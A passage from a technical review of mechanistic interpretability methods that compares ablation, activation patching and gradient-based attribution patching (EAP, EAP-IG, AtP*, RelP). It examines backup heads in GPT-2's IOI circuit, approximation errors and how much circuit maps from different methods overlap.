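The choice of which model states to measure matters far more than the choice between ablation and gradients. No method exceeds 0.665 in the intact model, but all three exceed 0.9 when they compare the intact model with the model after the removal. Measuring only after the removal gives intermediate results, because that ranking also includes heads that were already important before it.

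Recovery of the backups also depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much the ablation disturbs the model. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Removing the 16 best matches recovered the backups with an average score of only 0.40. Normalisation does not explain the recovery, since holding the normalisation statistics at their values in the intact model raised the score from 0.941 to 0.983.

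The method's ROC-AUC is high, but its top eight heads include only four of the eight known backups, and its top 20 include about six. The list of known backups is incomplete, so some of the other highly ranked heads may also be backups. To test this, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the method's top eight heads at their original activities, which prevented them from compensating. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they froze the eight known backups and 0.27 when they froze random heads.

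They also measured incompleteness, the gap between how the full model and a circuit respond to the same removal. Adding the top eight heads to a circuit without backups reduced the gap from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding random heads left it at 0.50. Adding the eight heads with the largest effects after removal reduced it to 0.18, although only one was a known backup. A circuit can therefore reproduce the size of the model's response without containing the same backups.

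### Tests on eight other models

No other model has a documented list of backups, so Gong and colleagues used a less direct test on eight models with up to 8 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens. They removed each model's four strongest induction heads, which help with this task, and then the ten heads that their method ranked highest. In all eight models, removing these ten lowered the log-probability of the right tokens more than removing ten random heads did, with a drop between 1.9 and 22.5 times as large.

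This shows that the selected heads matter, but not that conditional measurement was needed to find them. Averaged over model families, the ratio was 6.7 for conditional co-ablation and 6.9 for AtP* GradDrop, which scored the heads only in the intact model. The test counts all the damage from removing the extra heads, including damage their removal would cause in the intact model, so a method can also score well by finding heads that are already important there.

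In a more specific test, Gong and colleagues checked whether the scores predict how much each head contributes to repair. They ran the test 12 times in GPT-2 small, using three prompt forms for each of four kinds of primary head. They measured each head's contribution by freezing the heads one at a time after the removal. The contributions correlated positively with the method's ranking in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12. Conditional co-ablation works well for the IOI backups, but the evidence that it identifies individual backups elsewhere is weak.

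The method also depends on knowing what to remove first. Removing just one of the three name movers gave a score of 0.94, but removing all three along with four unrelated heads lowered the score to 0.74. The method can therefore extend an existing map, but it does not solve Mueller's problem of finding redundant components when none are known.

### Group knockouts in the IOI circuit

Interactions also change the effect of ablating a whole group. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that a group's joint noising effect equals the sum of its members' separate effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more members. A group of 26 heads has more than 67 million such subsets, so researchers learn little about the group's joint effect by measuring each head alone.

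In one experiment on 1,000 indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, heads were ablated by replacing their activations with those from prompts containing three unrelated names. Ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by 4.75. Ablating all the heads did less damage than ablating only the circuit on 860 of the 1,000 prompts.

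The 118 heads outside the circuit explain this. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so they help the model choose the right name. When the circuit has already been removed, ablating them raises the logit difference by 1.08, so they now push the model towards the wrong name.

The interaction between two removed components is positive if each matters more once the other is gone, as with C and D, and negative if each matters less, as with A and B, whose product is already 0 after losing one of them. The signs are reversed for the single-component interaction between noising and denoising, which was positive for an AND structure and negative for an OR structure.

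In the IOI circuit, the four S-inhibition heads have negative interactions with all nine heads that supply them with information about the repeated name. The strongest, −0.503, is between L8H6 and the induction head L5H5. This is consistent with the heads working in sequence, so that removing one makes the others less useful.

MLPs can also compensate for each other. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used mean ablation on GPT-2 small in a task of completing a range of years. Ablating MLP 1 lowered the output measure by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. The excess was similar, at 0.194, with resample ablation.

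### Do the two studies disagree about the backups?

Gong and colleagues identify the known backups by measuring how much their effects grow after the name movers are removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues find almost no growth for three of the four backups that behave most like name movers. The table lists each backup's noising effect in their study, with the name movers present and with all three name movers ablated.

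| Backup | Resembles a name mover | Effect with name movers | Effect without name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | Yes | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| L10H1 | Yes | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| L9H0 | Yes | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| L10H6 | Yes | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| L9H7 | No | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| L11H9 | No | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| L10H2 | No | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| L11H2 | No | −0.36 | 0.24 |

Gong and colleagues set head outputs to zero, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced them with activations from a matching prompt that used other names. Zeroing removes a name mover's output, whereas replacement can make the head write an unrelated name. Later heads could respond differently to each change, and zeroing also tends to cause more repair through normalisation.

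The replacement value is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When Gong and colleagues repeated their test with mean ablation and with resampled activities, the recovery scores rose to 0.974 and 0.961. But they took the resampled activities from other IOI prompts, at random token positions, so they did not reproduce Vaidyanathan and colleagues' intervention.

The output measures differ more. Vaidyanathan and colleagues consider only the logits of the two names, while Gong and colleagues' conditional co-ablation counts changes in every token's logit. On average, only about 0.2% of the backups' effect on this second measure lay along the difference between the two names' logits. A head could therefore rank high on it even if the head's effect on the choice of name hardly changed.

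The studies also agree more closely about the backups as a group than about individual heads. Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers raised the average effect of a backup on the logit difference from 0.05 to 0.10. The average of the effects in the table rises from 0.06 to 0.19, with about four-fifths of the increase coming from L10H2 and L11H2. Both studies find that L10H6 becomes more important, although Gong and colleagues measured its direct contribution, which rose from 0.07 to 0.21.

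Another possibility is that the remaining backups compensate for each other. L10H10 could contribute more to the answer after the name movers are removed, yet ablating it might have no larger effect than before if the other backups made up for its loss. Its larger contribution would appear only in interactions among several backups, which neither study measured head by head. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to run both interventions on the same prompts and report each backup's effect under both output measures.

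## When do gradient estimates miss what interventions find?

Exact patching needs a separate run for each component, and testing components in combination needs many more. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion components in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, when they treat each neuron at each position of a 1,024-token prompt separately. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all of them in three passes. It often correctly identifies the components with the largest effects, but in some models its estimates bear no relation to the exact effects. Other disagreements with interventions remain even when the estimates are exact.

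### A straight-line estimate

Let M(a) be the output measure, such as the logit difference, as a function of one component's activity a. Patching replaces a with a + δ, where δ is the difference between the component's activities in the two runs. The exact effect is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term of the Taylor series for this effect:

Δ ≈ ∇M(a) · δ.

The gradient ∇M(a) is the rate at which the output changes at the original activity. Multiplying it by δ assumes that this rate stays the same all the way to the new activity.

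Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, apply the same estimate to edges and call the method edge attribution patching (EAP). If z_u and z′_u are the sender's outputs in the clean and corrupted runs, and ∇_v M is the gradient with respect to the receiver's input, the edge from u to v scores

(z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v M.

A receiver's input is the sum of earlier components' outputs, so the gradient at that input can be used to estimate the effect of every edge into the receiver. Estimating the effects of all edges takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges the model has.

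### Gradients in the five-component network

In the network Y = A·B + (C + D − C·D) + E, the gradient of Y with respect to A is B, and the gradient with respect to C is 1 − D. Each gradient estimate in the table is the gradient multiplied by the difference between the clean and corrupted activities, which is 1 for A, B, C and D, and 0 for E.

| Component | Score with clean gradients | Score with corrupted gradients | Score with averaged gradients |
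|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column uses integrated gradients, a method from research on input attribution. It moves all the activities together along the straight line from the corrupted run to the clean run and averages the gradients along that line. With A = B = C = D = t, the gradient for A is t and the gradient for C is 1 − t, and both average 0.5 as t goes from 0 to 1. The scores add up to 2, the full difference between the two outputs. They add up to the full difference in any smooth network, because the small changes in output along the line sum to the whole change.

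Averaging gives all four components a score of 0.5, so they all appear on the map, but the scores no longer show that A and B form an AND and that C and D form an OR. Averaging also doesn't improve the estimate of patching, because the first two columns already match noising and denoising exactly, while the average matches neither.

The result depends on which components move along the line. If only A moves and the others keep their clean values, the gradient with respect to A is always B = 1, so the average gradient is 1, which equals the noising effect. Averaging gradients along a single component's path therefore reduces approximation error, but moving all components at once changes the quantity being estimated.

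### Approximation error and interaction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error of the estimate as

Δ − ∇M(a) · δ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

where H contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the component's activity. The interaction between noising and denoising had a similar formula, δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B, but it multiplied the component's change by the change in its bypass. The approximation error involves the component's change alone.

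Noising and denoising can have very different effects when the output is (m + b)², where m is the component's contribution and b is the bypass's. Suppose m is 0 in the corrupted run and 0.1 in the clean run, while b is 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run. Corrupting m in the clean run (noising) lowers the output from 1.21 to 1, an effect of 0.21, which the clean gradient estimates as 2.2 × 0.1 = 0.22. Restoring m in the corrupted run (denoising) raises the output from 0 to 0.01, an effect the corrupted gradient estimates as 0. Both estimates are off by only 0.01, but the two true effects differ by 0.20. A gradient map can therefore approximate noising very well and still differ greatly from a denoising map.

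Zhang and Wang also looked for the source of the curvature. In three model families, the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the nonlinear function inside each MLP neuron, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than making no correction.

Zhang and Wang propose a reliability score, |δᵀHδ| divided by twice the size of the estimate. In the squared example, the score is 0.02 / 0.44, or about 0.045, which matches the actual error of about 4.5% of the estimate. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Adding ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate removes the leading part of the error, and splitting the patch into K smaller steps lowers the bound on the rest by a factor of K². With five steps, they reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. But each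 second-order calculation takes one forward and two backward passes, while exact patching of one component takes one forward pass. The correction therefore saves compute only when one calculation can cover many components.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

A nonlinearity right next to the component does cause large errors in gradient estimates for an attention head's queries and keys. The head converts query–key scores into attention weights with softmax, which is almost flat when one position has nearly all the weight. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and the score of one exceeds the other's by 8. The higher-scoring position has a weight of 0.9997, and the gradient of that weight with respect to the gap in scores is about 0.0003. If patching a key reduces the gap to 0, the weight falls by about 0.5, but the linear estimate is a fall of 0.003.

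Kramár and colleagues fix this by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the computation after them. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In Pythia-12B, on a prompt about cities and countries, this correction accounted for most of their improvement for attention components.

Their other fix, GradDrop, is for effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate becomes 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. GradDrop blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, recalculates the scores, and averages their absolute values. In the example, blocking the later layer leaves only the direct effect of 1. In Pythia-12B, GradDrop corrected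 three neurons that the plain estimate had ranked far too low. Two of them had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected if effects nearly cancel, but the third had no direct effect.

GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for each layer, and it helps less over many prompts because accidental cancellations differ from prompt to prompt. Its scores also differ from the total effect that exact patching measures. In the network Y = B − A, where B copies A, A's direct effect on Y and its effect through B cancel completely. A therefore scores 0 under exact patching, but its GradDrop score is positive. The positive score is useful for finding A's connections, but it is an error if the aim is to reproduce activation patching.

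AtP* combines both repairs. Kramár and colleagues recommend it for single pairs of prompts. For averages over many prompts, they suggest using only the softmax repair for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

### Zero gradients

Some output measures have a gradient of 0 in the clean run. The KL divergence from the full model's output is 0 there, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is 0 for every component. In the five-component network, the same happens with the squared distance from the clean output, (Y − 3)². Noising A raises it from 0 to 1, but every component's gradient includes the factor 2(Y − 3), which is 0 in the clean run. The estimate of 0 for A is therefore an approximation error, unlike the estimate of 0 that C gets from the clean gradient of Y, which matches C's noising effect.

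Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, avoid this problem by combining EAP with integrated gradients, a method they call EAP-IG. They blend the token embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, run the model on each blend, and average the gradients. Five blends were enough, so the method takes about five times as much compute as EAP. The blends include the clean prompt but not the fully corrupted one, which shifts the average slightly towards noising. If the activities in the five-component network changed in proportion to the blends, five blends would give A and B 0.6 each and C and D 0.4 each.

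In GPT-2 small, EAP-IG produced circuits at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks tested. The gaps were largest on subject-verb agreement and on naming the category of an object. For subject-verb agreement, EAP did not give a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP, and its circuits preserved none of the behaviour until they had 1,000 edges.

Better approximation of individual edges explains only part of this. EAP-IG's scores had a higher Pearson correlation with exact patching than EAP's on every task, always above 0.8. But its average error was barely smaller, and its full ranking of edges agreed less well with the exact ranking than EAP's did. A simpler method, which averages the gradients from the clean and corrupted runs, did about as well as EAP-IG on five of the six tasks. In the five-component network, using both runs adds the components that noising misses, so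 EAP-IG may build better circuits partly because it estimates something broader than the effect of noising.

Gradient methods can find less faithful circuits than exact patching does. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, with logit difference as the metric, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

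### Replacing gradients with relevance rules

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the three passes of attribution patching but change how the backward pass treats nonlinear steps. Their method uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes an output score backwards through the network by a fixed rule for each type of layer. The rules treat several quantities as constants:

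- the number by which a normalisation layer divides
- the weights with which a head attends to each position
- the factor by which an MLP neuron's nonlinear function scales its input

The resulting coefficient takes the place of the gradient, and the method multiplies it by the change in activity as before.

On 100 pairs of IOI prompts with the two names swapped, RelP's scores for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.956 with activation patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. RelP also outperformed attribution patching in the other seven models, which had up to 7 billion parameters, though the gains were smaller for attention outputs. This may be because RelP treats attention weights as fixed. If a component affects the output only by changing where a later head attends, as the S-inhibition heads do to the name movers, the relevance rules give that effect no score.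 Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest choosing the attention rules more carefully and point out that the rules have to suit each architecture.

### Checks against exact patching

Comparisons between attribution patching and exact patching have given very different results. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* compares the two methods on the same prompts in Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model in these comparisons. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares them in GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, which turn images and instructions into robot actions. Syed and colleagues reported an R² of 0.27, or a correlation of about 0.52, in a small language model that completes descriptions of Python functions.

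| Source | Network | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* | Llama-3.1-70B, attention heads | 0.983 | 0.60 |
| *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* | GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* | π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| Syed and colleagues | Small language model, edges | 0.52 | Not reported |
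| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | GPT-2 Large, MLP outputs | 0.006 | Not reported |

In Llama-3.1-70B, the estimates were adequate for choosing a set of strong heads, but not for comparing two heads far down the ranking of 5,120. The two methods shared 19 of their top 20 heads, 45 of their top 50 and about 136 of their top 150. A few large effects can dominate the Pearson correlation, while the Spearman correlation depends mostly on the thousands of weak heads. The preprint also uses attribution patching in 16 other models, but cautions that the check on one model doesn't establish the same accuracy in the rest.

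Model size does not explain the pattern, since agreement was close in the 70-billion-parameter model and weak in the small one. Component size may explain some of it. Kramár and colleagues expect better estimates for heads and neurons than for whole layers, where a patch makes a larger change. But the same comparison gave opposite results in the two robot models, so a successful check on one architecture is not evidence about another.

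Gradient estimates can rank edges usefully even when they correlate only weakly with the exact effects. Syed and colleagues found that EAP's estimates were on average about twice as large as the exact effects, because the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off as they moved an edge towards its corrupted value. EAP still recovered previously published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks.

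### Using exact measurements to correct the estimates

The usual safeguard is to patch the highest-scoring components and measure their effects directly. This removes false positives but doesn't find components that the estimate wrongly scored near zero. To put an upper bound on the size of any missed effect, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the remaining components and compare results with and without a given component in the subset. This assumes that effects roughly add up, so strong interactions between components can make the bound inaccurate.

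Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use exact measurements of some components to correct the estimates for others. On a single prompt, the estimates for many components have errors of the same sign, so they patch a sample of components with small and large scores, take the median error, and add it to every estimate they have not checked. They use the remaining compute to patch the components with the largest scores. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements per layer, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same compute only to patch the components with the largest scores.

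A component's error also tends to recur across prompts of the same task, so averaging over more prompts does not remove it. For attention heads in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues measured each head's average error on calibration prompts and added it to the estimates for new prompts. On a fact-completion task, this cut the error in the heads' average effects by 75% to 79%. They project that the calibration will save more computation than it uses within a few thousand prompts. It needs a representative sample, because a correction based only on cases where the estimates happened to be large can increase the error.

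### Disagreements that remain with exact estimates

If attribution and an intervention measure different things, better gradients won't make their results agree. For example, the two may use different replacement values. Attribution can use any of the usual ones. To estimate zero ablation, a researcher sets δ to −a. For component E of the five-component network, this gives 1 × (−1) = −1, exactly the change that zero ablation produced.

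Gradient estimates and interventions can also disagree because a study averages them over prompts differently. Kramár and colleagues define a component's true importance as the absolute value of its average effect, but their estimate averages the absolute values of the estimated effects. A component that raises the output by 1 on one prompt and lowers it by 1 on another has a true importance of 0 and an estimated importance of 1, even if the gradient estimate is exact on both prompts. They average absolute values so that estimates with opposite signs don't cancel and hide a component.

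Even exact ablation of one head at a time would miss some of the IOI circuit's backup heads, because many of them get low scores.

To find out which kind of disagreement they have, researchers can patch the disputed components exactly, using the same prompts, direction, output measure and averaging as the attribution. If the exact effects differ from the gradient scores, the approximation is causing the disagreement. If they match, the two maps measure different effects, and the researchers have to decide which one they want to measure.

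## How much do maps from different methods overlap?

In published comparisons, agreement between methods ranges from nearly identical lists of components to almost unrelated rankings. Agreement is highest when two methods accurately measure the same quantity, and usually partial when they score components differently. The figures are hard to compare because studies use different measures of overlap, and each measure depends on how many components the maps contain.

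### Three measures of overlap

Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked components that two methods have in common. Jaccard overlap is the number of components two maps share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two maps each contain 10 heads and share 5, their top-10 overlap is 50% and their Jaccard overlap is 5/15, or 0.33. Two maps of equal size with a Jaccard overlap of J share a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of their components.

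If the maps differ in size, their Jaccard overlap cannot reach 1. For example, if a map of 100 heads contains every head in a map of 10, their Jaccard overlap is only 0.1.

Rank correlation compares how two methods rank all the components, so it needs no cut-off. But it counts weak components as much as strong ones, which is why attribution and activation patching in Llama-3.1-70B could share 19 of their top 20 heads and still have a Spearman correlation of only 0.60. Two methods can also have a high correlation because they agree on thousands of weak heads, even if they disagree on the strongest ten.

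### How much overlap would chance produce?

Two maps can share components by chance. If they contain m and n of a network's N components, picked at random, they share m·n/N components on average. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so two random sets of 10 heads share an average of 10 × 10/144, or about 0.7 heads.

The hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement, gives the probability of each possible overlap. Two random sets of 10 heads share none 48% of the time, one 38%, two 12%, and three or more about 2%. Three shared heads would therefore be unlikely by chance, even though the Jaccard overlap is only 3/17, or 0.18. Hanna and colleagues use this distribution to test whether circuits overlap significantly.

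Larger maps overlap more by chance. Two independently chosen random sets of 72 of the 144 heads share 36 on average, which gives a Jaccard overlap of about 0.33. Two maps of 10 heads that share 5 have the same Jaccard overlap, but by chance they would share only about 0.7 heads on average.

These calculations assume that every component is equally likely to be chosen. The preprint *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) shows that this assumption can affect the conclusion. Sheng and Fu extracted circuits from two versions of a model and compared the ten highest-scoring groups of connections in each. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.163. Drawing groups at random with equal probability gave 0.126, so the observed overlap appeared to exceed chance (p = 0.04). Weighting the probabilities by the groups' scores gave 0.155, and the difference was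 no longer significant (p = 0.32).

The rule for breaking ties had a much larger effect. Sheng and Fu also ranked attention heads by the number of circuit connections that pass through them, and many heads tied. When they broke ties by head index, the two models' top-ten lists had a Jaccard overlap of 0.666. Breaking ties at random reduced it to 0.028, although the circuits and scores were the same.

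### Direct comparisons

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a preprint on five open models, Li and Subramani (2026) make the largest comparison of two attribution methods. Another preprint, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), compares attribution with both ablation and patching. The table lists their results with those of other studies. The chance levels for Li and Subramani's circuits and for Llama-3.1-70B are calculated from the set sizes.

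| Source | Methods | Model and task | Units | Agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* | Attribution and activation patching | Llama-3.1-70B, finding heads that carry information about the task | Heads | 19 of the top 20 | 0.08 |
| *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* | Attribution and activation patching | GR00T N1.7, robot instructions | Layers | Spearman 0.972 | 0 |
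| *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* | Attribution and activation patching | π0.5, robot instructions | Layers | Spearman about 0.1 | 0 |
| *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* | Attribution and ablation | Transformer, effects of evidence | Sets of heads | Pearson 0.88–0.92 | 0 |
| *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* | Attribution and mean patching | Transformer, effects of evidence | Sets of heads | Pearson 0.78–0.88 | 0 |
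| Sheng and Fu | Routing score and mean ablation | Small proof model, nine tasks | Heads | 31 of 90 (dense), 46 of 90 (sparse) | 8.8 |
| Sheng and Fu | Routing score and activation patching | Small proof model, nine tasks | Heads | 32 of 90 (dense), 39 of 90 (sparse) | 8.8 |
| Li and Subramani | EAP-IG and RelP | Five models, six tasks | Heads and MLPs | Jaccard 0.23 | About 0.05 |
| Li and Subramani | EAP-IG and RelP | Five models, six tasks | MLP neurons | Jaccard 0.16 | About 0.005 |

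Maps from different methods overlap partly under some conditions and disagree almost completely under others. Every comparison of sets in the table shows more overlap than chance, but only the one in Llama-3.1-70B comes close to complete agreement. In π0.5, the two rankings are almost unrelated. Agreement between noising and denoising varies just as widely, with rank correlations from 0.10 to 0.996 in the models that Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested. The noising and denoising maps of the five-component network have no components in common, but that is not typical of these results.

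The disagreement in π0.5 depends partly on the inputs. Leaving out the perturbations labeled directional raised the Spearman correlation roughly 2.5-fold to 0.251, but the Pearson correlation barely changed, at 0.097. For the remaining perturbations, attribution followed activation patching reasonably well in the early layers and increasingly underestimated the effects in later ones.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* sampled 500 sets of attention heads and compared each set's cumulative attribution score with the effect of ablating the set and the effects of patching average activities in two directions. Attribution correlated more strongly with ablation than with patching in all three test conditions. These correlations do not show that the methods rank individual heads in the same order. A few strong heads could produce much of the agreement, because any set that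 contains one would tend to score highly under every method.

In a 2019 study, Serrano and Smith found that how much attention a token receives correlates weakly with gradient-based measures of its importance, according to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026). The study ranked tokens, not attention heads, so it is not evidence about the overlap of component maps.

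### Routing scores and intervention effects

Sheng and Fu's model has about 416 million parameters and 1,024 attention heads. It predicts the next step in short logical proofs written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. They tested a dense version and a sparse version with 75% of the weights fixed at zero.

For each of nine tasks, they selected the ten heads with the highest routing scores, meaning the heads that the most connections in the extracted circuit pass through. This gave 90 selections, with some heads selected for more than one task. They also intervened on each of the 1,024 heads separately, once by mean ablation and once by patching from a prompt that usually had a different answer. They listed the 100 heads with the largest effects on prediction error for each task.

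Of the 90 selected heads, between 31 and 46 were on these lists, compared with about nine expected by chance. The routing score therefore helps identify which heads matter, but between half and two-thirds of its selections were outside the top tenth by measured effect. Jaccard overlap would be a poor measure here, because a list of ten cannot score above 0.1 against a list of 100, even if the longer list contains all ten.

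The chance level may also be too low, because it assumes a uniform choice among all heads, while the selected heads were concentrated in particular layers. If heads in those layers tend to have large effects, random choices from the same layers would match the lists more often. Ties were also broken by head number, so another rule could give a different count.

### Two attribution methods on the same tasks

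Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG, which averages gradients between the corrupted and clean prompts, with RelP, which replaces gradients with relevance rules. They used models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the highest-scoring 10% of components. They defined the task's circuit as all components selected for at least half of the prompts.

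The two methods' scores for the same prompt had an average Spearman correlation of 0.36. Their circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23, so circuits of equal size would share about 37% of their components. The scores agreed best in the two Llama models, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.61, but the circuits' Jaccard overlap in those models was still only 0.15 to 0.45.

The average overlap was lower for neurons (0.16) than for heads and MLPs, but further above chance. In Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG circuits contained an average of 2,242 of about 240,000 neurons, and two random sets of that size would have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.005.

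Some of the disagreement comes from the kinds of component each method selects. In the two Gemma models, MLPs made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the components in EAP-IG's circuits. Attention heads made up a much larger share of RelP's circuits in Gemma 2 2B, between 39% and 81% depending on the task.

The methods also used different reference states. Li and Subramani calculated RelP's scores in the corrupted run, which corresponds to denoising, while EAP-IG averages over several blends of the two prompts. In the five-component network, ordinary gradients in the corrupted run find only C and D, while averaged gradients find A, B, C and D. The Jaccard overlap is 0.5, even though both calculations are correct. The comparison of RelP with EAP-IG therefore does not isolate the effect of replacing gradients with relevance rules.

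Li and Subramani tested how much the circuits mattered by zero-ablating them and comparing the loss of accuracy with the loss from ablating random components of the same number and type. The additional loss averaged 56% of the model's original accuracy for EAP-IG's circuits of heads and MLPs, but only 11% for RelP's. The two methods' neuron circuits were about equally important to the tasks (49% for EAP-IG and 50% for RelP), even though most of their neurons differed.

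These results depended little on the replacement value. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that the choice of zero, mean or resample ablation can change which circuit a search finds. But when Li and Subramani ablated circuits they had already found, the accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 for heads and MLPs, and at least 0.80 for neurons.

### Circuits for different tasks

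Changing the attribution method altered the circuits more than changing the task did. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks, compared with 0.23 between EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task. An overlap of 0.56 means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their components.

The shared components were not specific to any task. Ablating a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLPs and three were attention heads. One of these heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Li and Subramani suggest that the MLPs may perform general operations that many tasks need, but they did not analyse them individually.

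The high overlap in the Gemma models may largely reflect EAP-IG's tendency to select MLPs. For an average prompt, it selected about 22 of the 26 MLPs in Gemma 2 2B. Two random sets of 22 from those 26 would have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.73, while the circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.83 and 0.88 in the two Gemma models.

Neuron circuits were more specific to their tasks, with almost no overlap between tasks except for two sets of questions from the same science benchmark. With EAP-IG, ablating a task's own neuron circuit lowered accuracy by about 29 percentage points more than ablating another task's. With RelP, the difference was about 27 points. However, few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. At the level of whole heads and MLPs, two methods can therefore agree because both find general-purpose components, not because both have identified how the model performs the task.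 Comparing the two methods' overlap on one task with their overlap across unrelated tasks would help distinguish these cases.

### Overlap and faithfulness

High overlap with a known circuit doesn't guarantee that a new circuit works. Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the components in the hand-built IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. A circuit chosen the same way for the year-completion task reached only 51%.

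Overlap counts every component or edge equally, but a single missing edge can break a circuit. On subject-verb agreement, EAP circuits with about 250 edges overlapped more with the circuit from exact patching than EAP-IG circuits did. But the EAP circuits had poor faithfulness, probably because they lacked the edge from the input to the first MLP. Component overlap also ignores connections, so a circuit can overlap well because it contains the right heads, yet lack the edges that supply their inputs.

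The five-component network shows how two circuits with the same overlap can differ in faithfulness. The reference circuit is A, B and C. Keeping these three clean and corrupting the rest leaves the output at its clean value of 3. The sets A, B, D and A, C, D each share two components with the reference, giving both a Jaccard overlap of 0.5. Keeping A, B and D clean also gives an output of 3, because D can replace C. Keeping A, C and D clean gives only 2, because A contributes nothing without B. Since the fully corrupted output is 1, the first set preserves 100% of the difference between the clean and corrupted outputs, and the second preserves 50%.

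Hanna and colleagues also tested whether the overlap between two tasks' circuits predicts how well one task's circuit performs the other task. Across nine tasks in GPT-2 small, faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86 with component overlap and 0.83 with edge overlap. Extreme cases accounted for much of the correlation, since circuits that share almost nothing rarely work on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones usually do.

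Moderate overlap was less informative. The components of the circuit for naming an object's category and the circuit for naming a country's capital had a Jaccard overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. Jaccard overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot capture this difference. Hanna and colleagues also measured the share of one circuit that the other contains, which depends on direction, but this overestimated the similarity of other pairs of tasks.

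Researchers have also judged gradient methods by faithfulness without measuring overlap. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of why language models make mistakes balancing parentheses, found in preliminary tests that edge attribution patching and similar approximations did not produce reasonably faithful circuits. The researchers used activation patching instead.

Hanna and colleagues recommend measuring faithfulness separately from overlap. They also suggest weighting each edge by its importance when measuring overlap, so that missing a crucial edge counts for more than missing a minor one. Researchers could calculate this only if published circuits included every edge's score.

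## Does low overlap mean that methods complement each other?

When two methods find different components, it is tempting to conclude that each has found what the other missed, and that joining the maps gives a fuller picture. Low overlap has three possible explanations, and only one of them supports that conclusion:

- **Different targets:** the methods measure different dependencies, and both maps are correct.
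- **Noise:** the methods estimate the same map from a limited set of prompts, and each estimate has its own errors.
- **Non-uniqueness:** many maps explain the behaviour equally well, and each method returns one of them.

### What each explanation predicts

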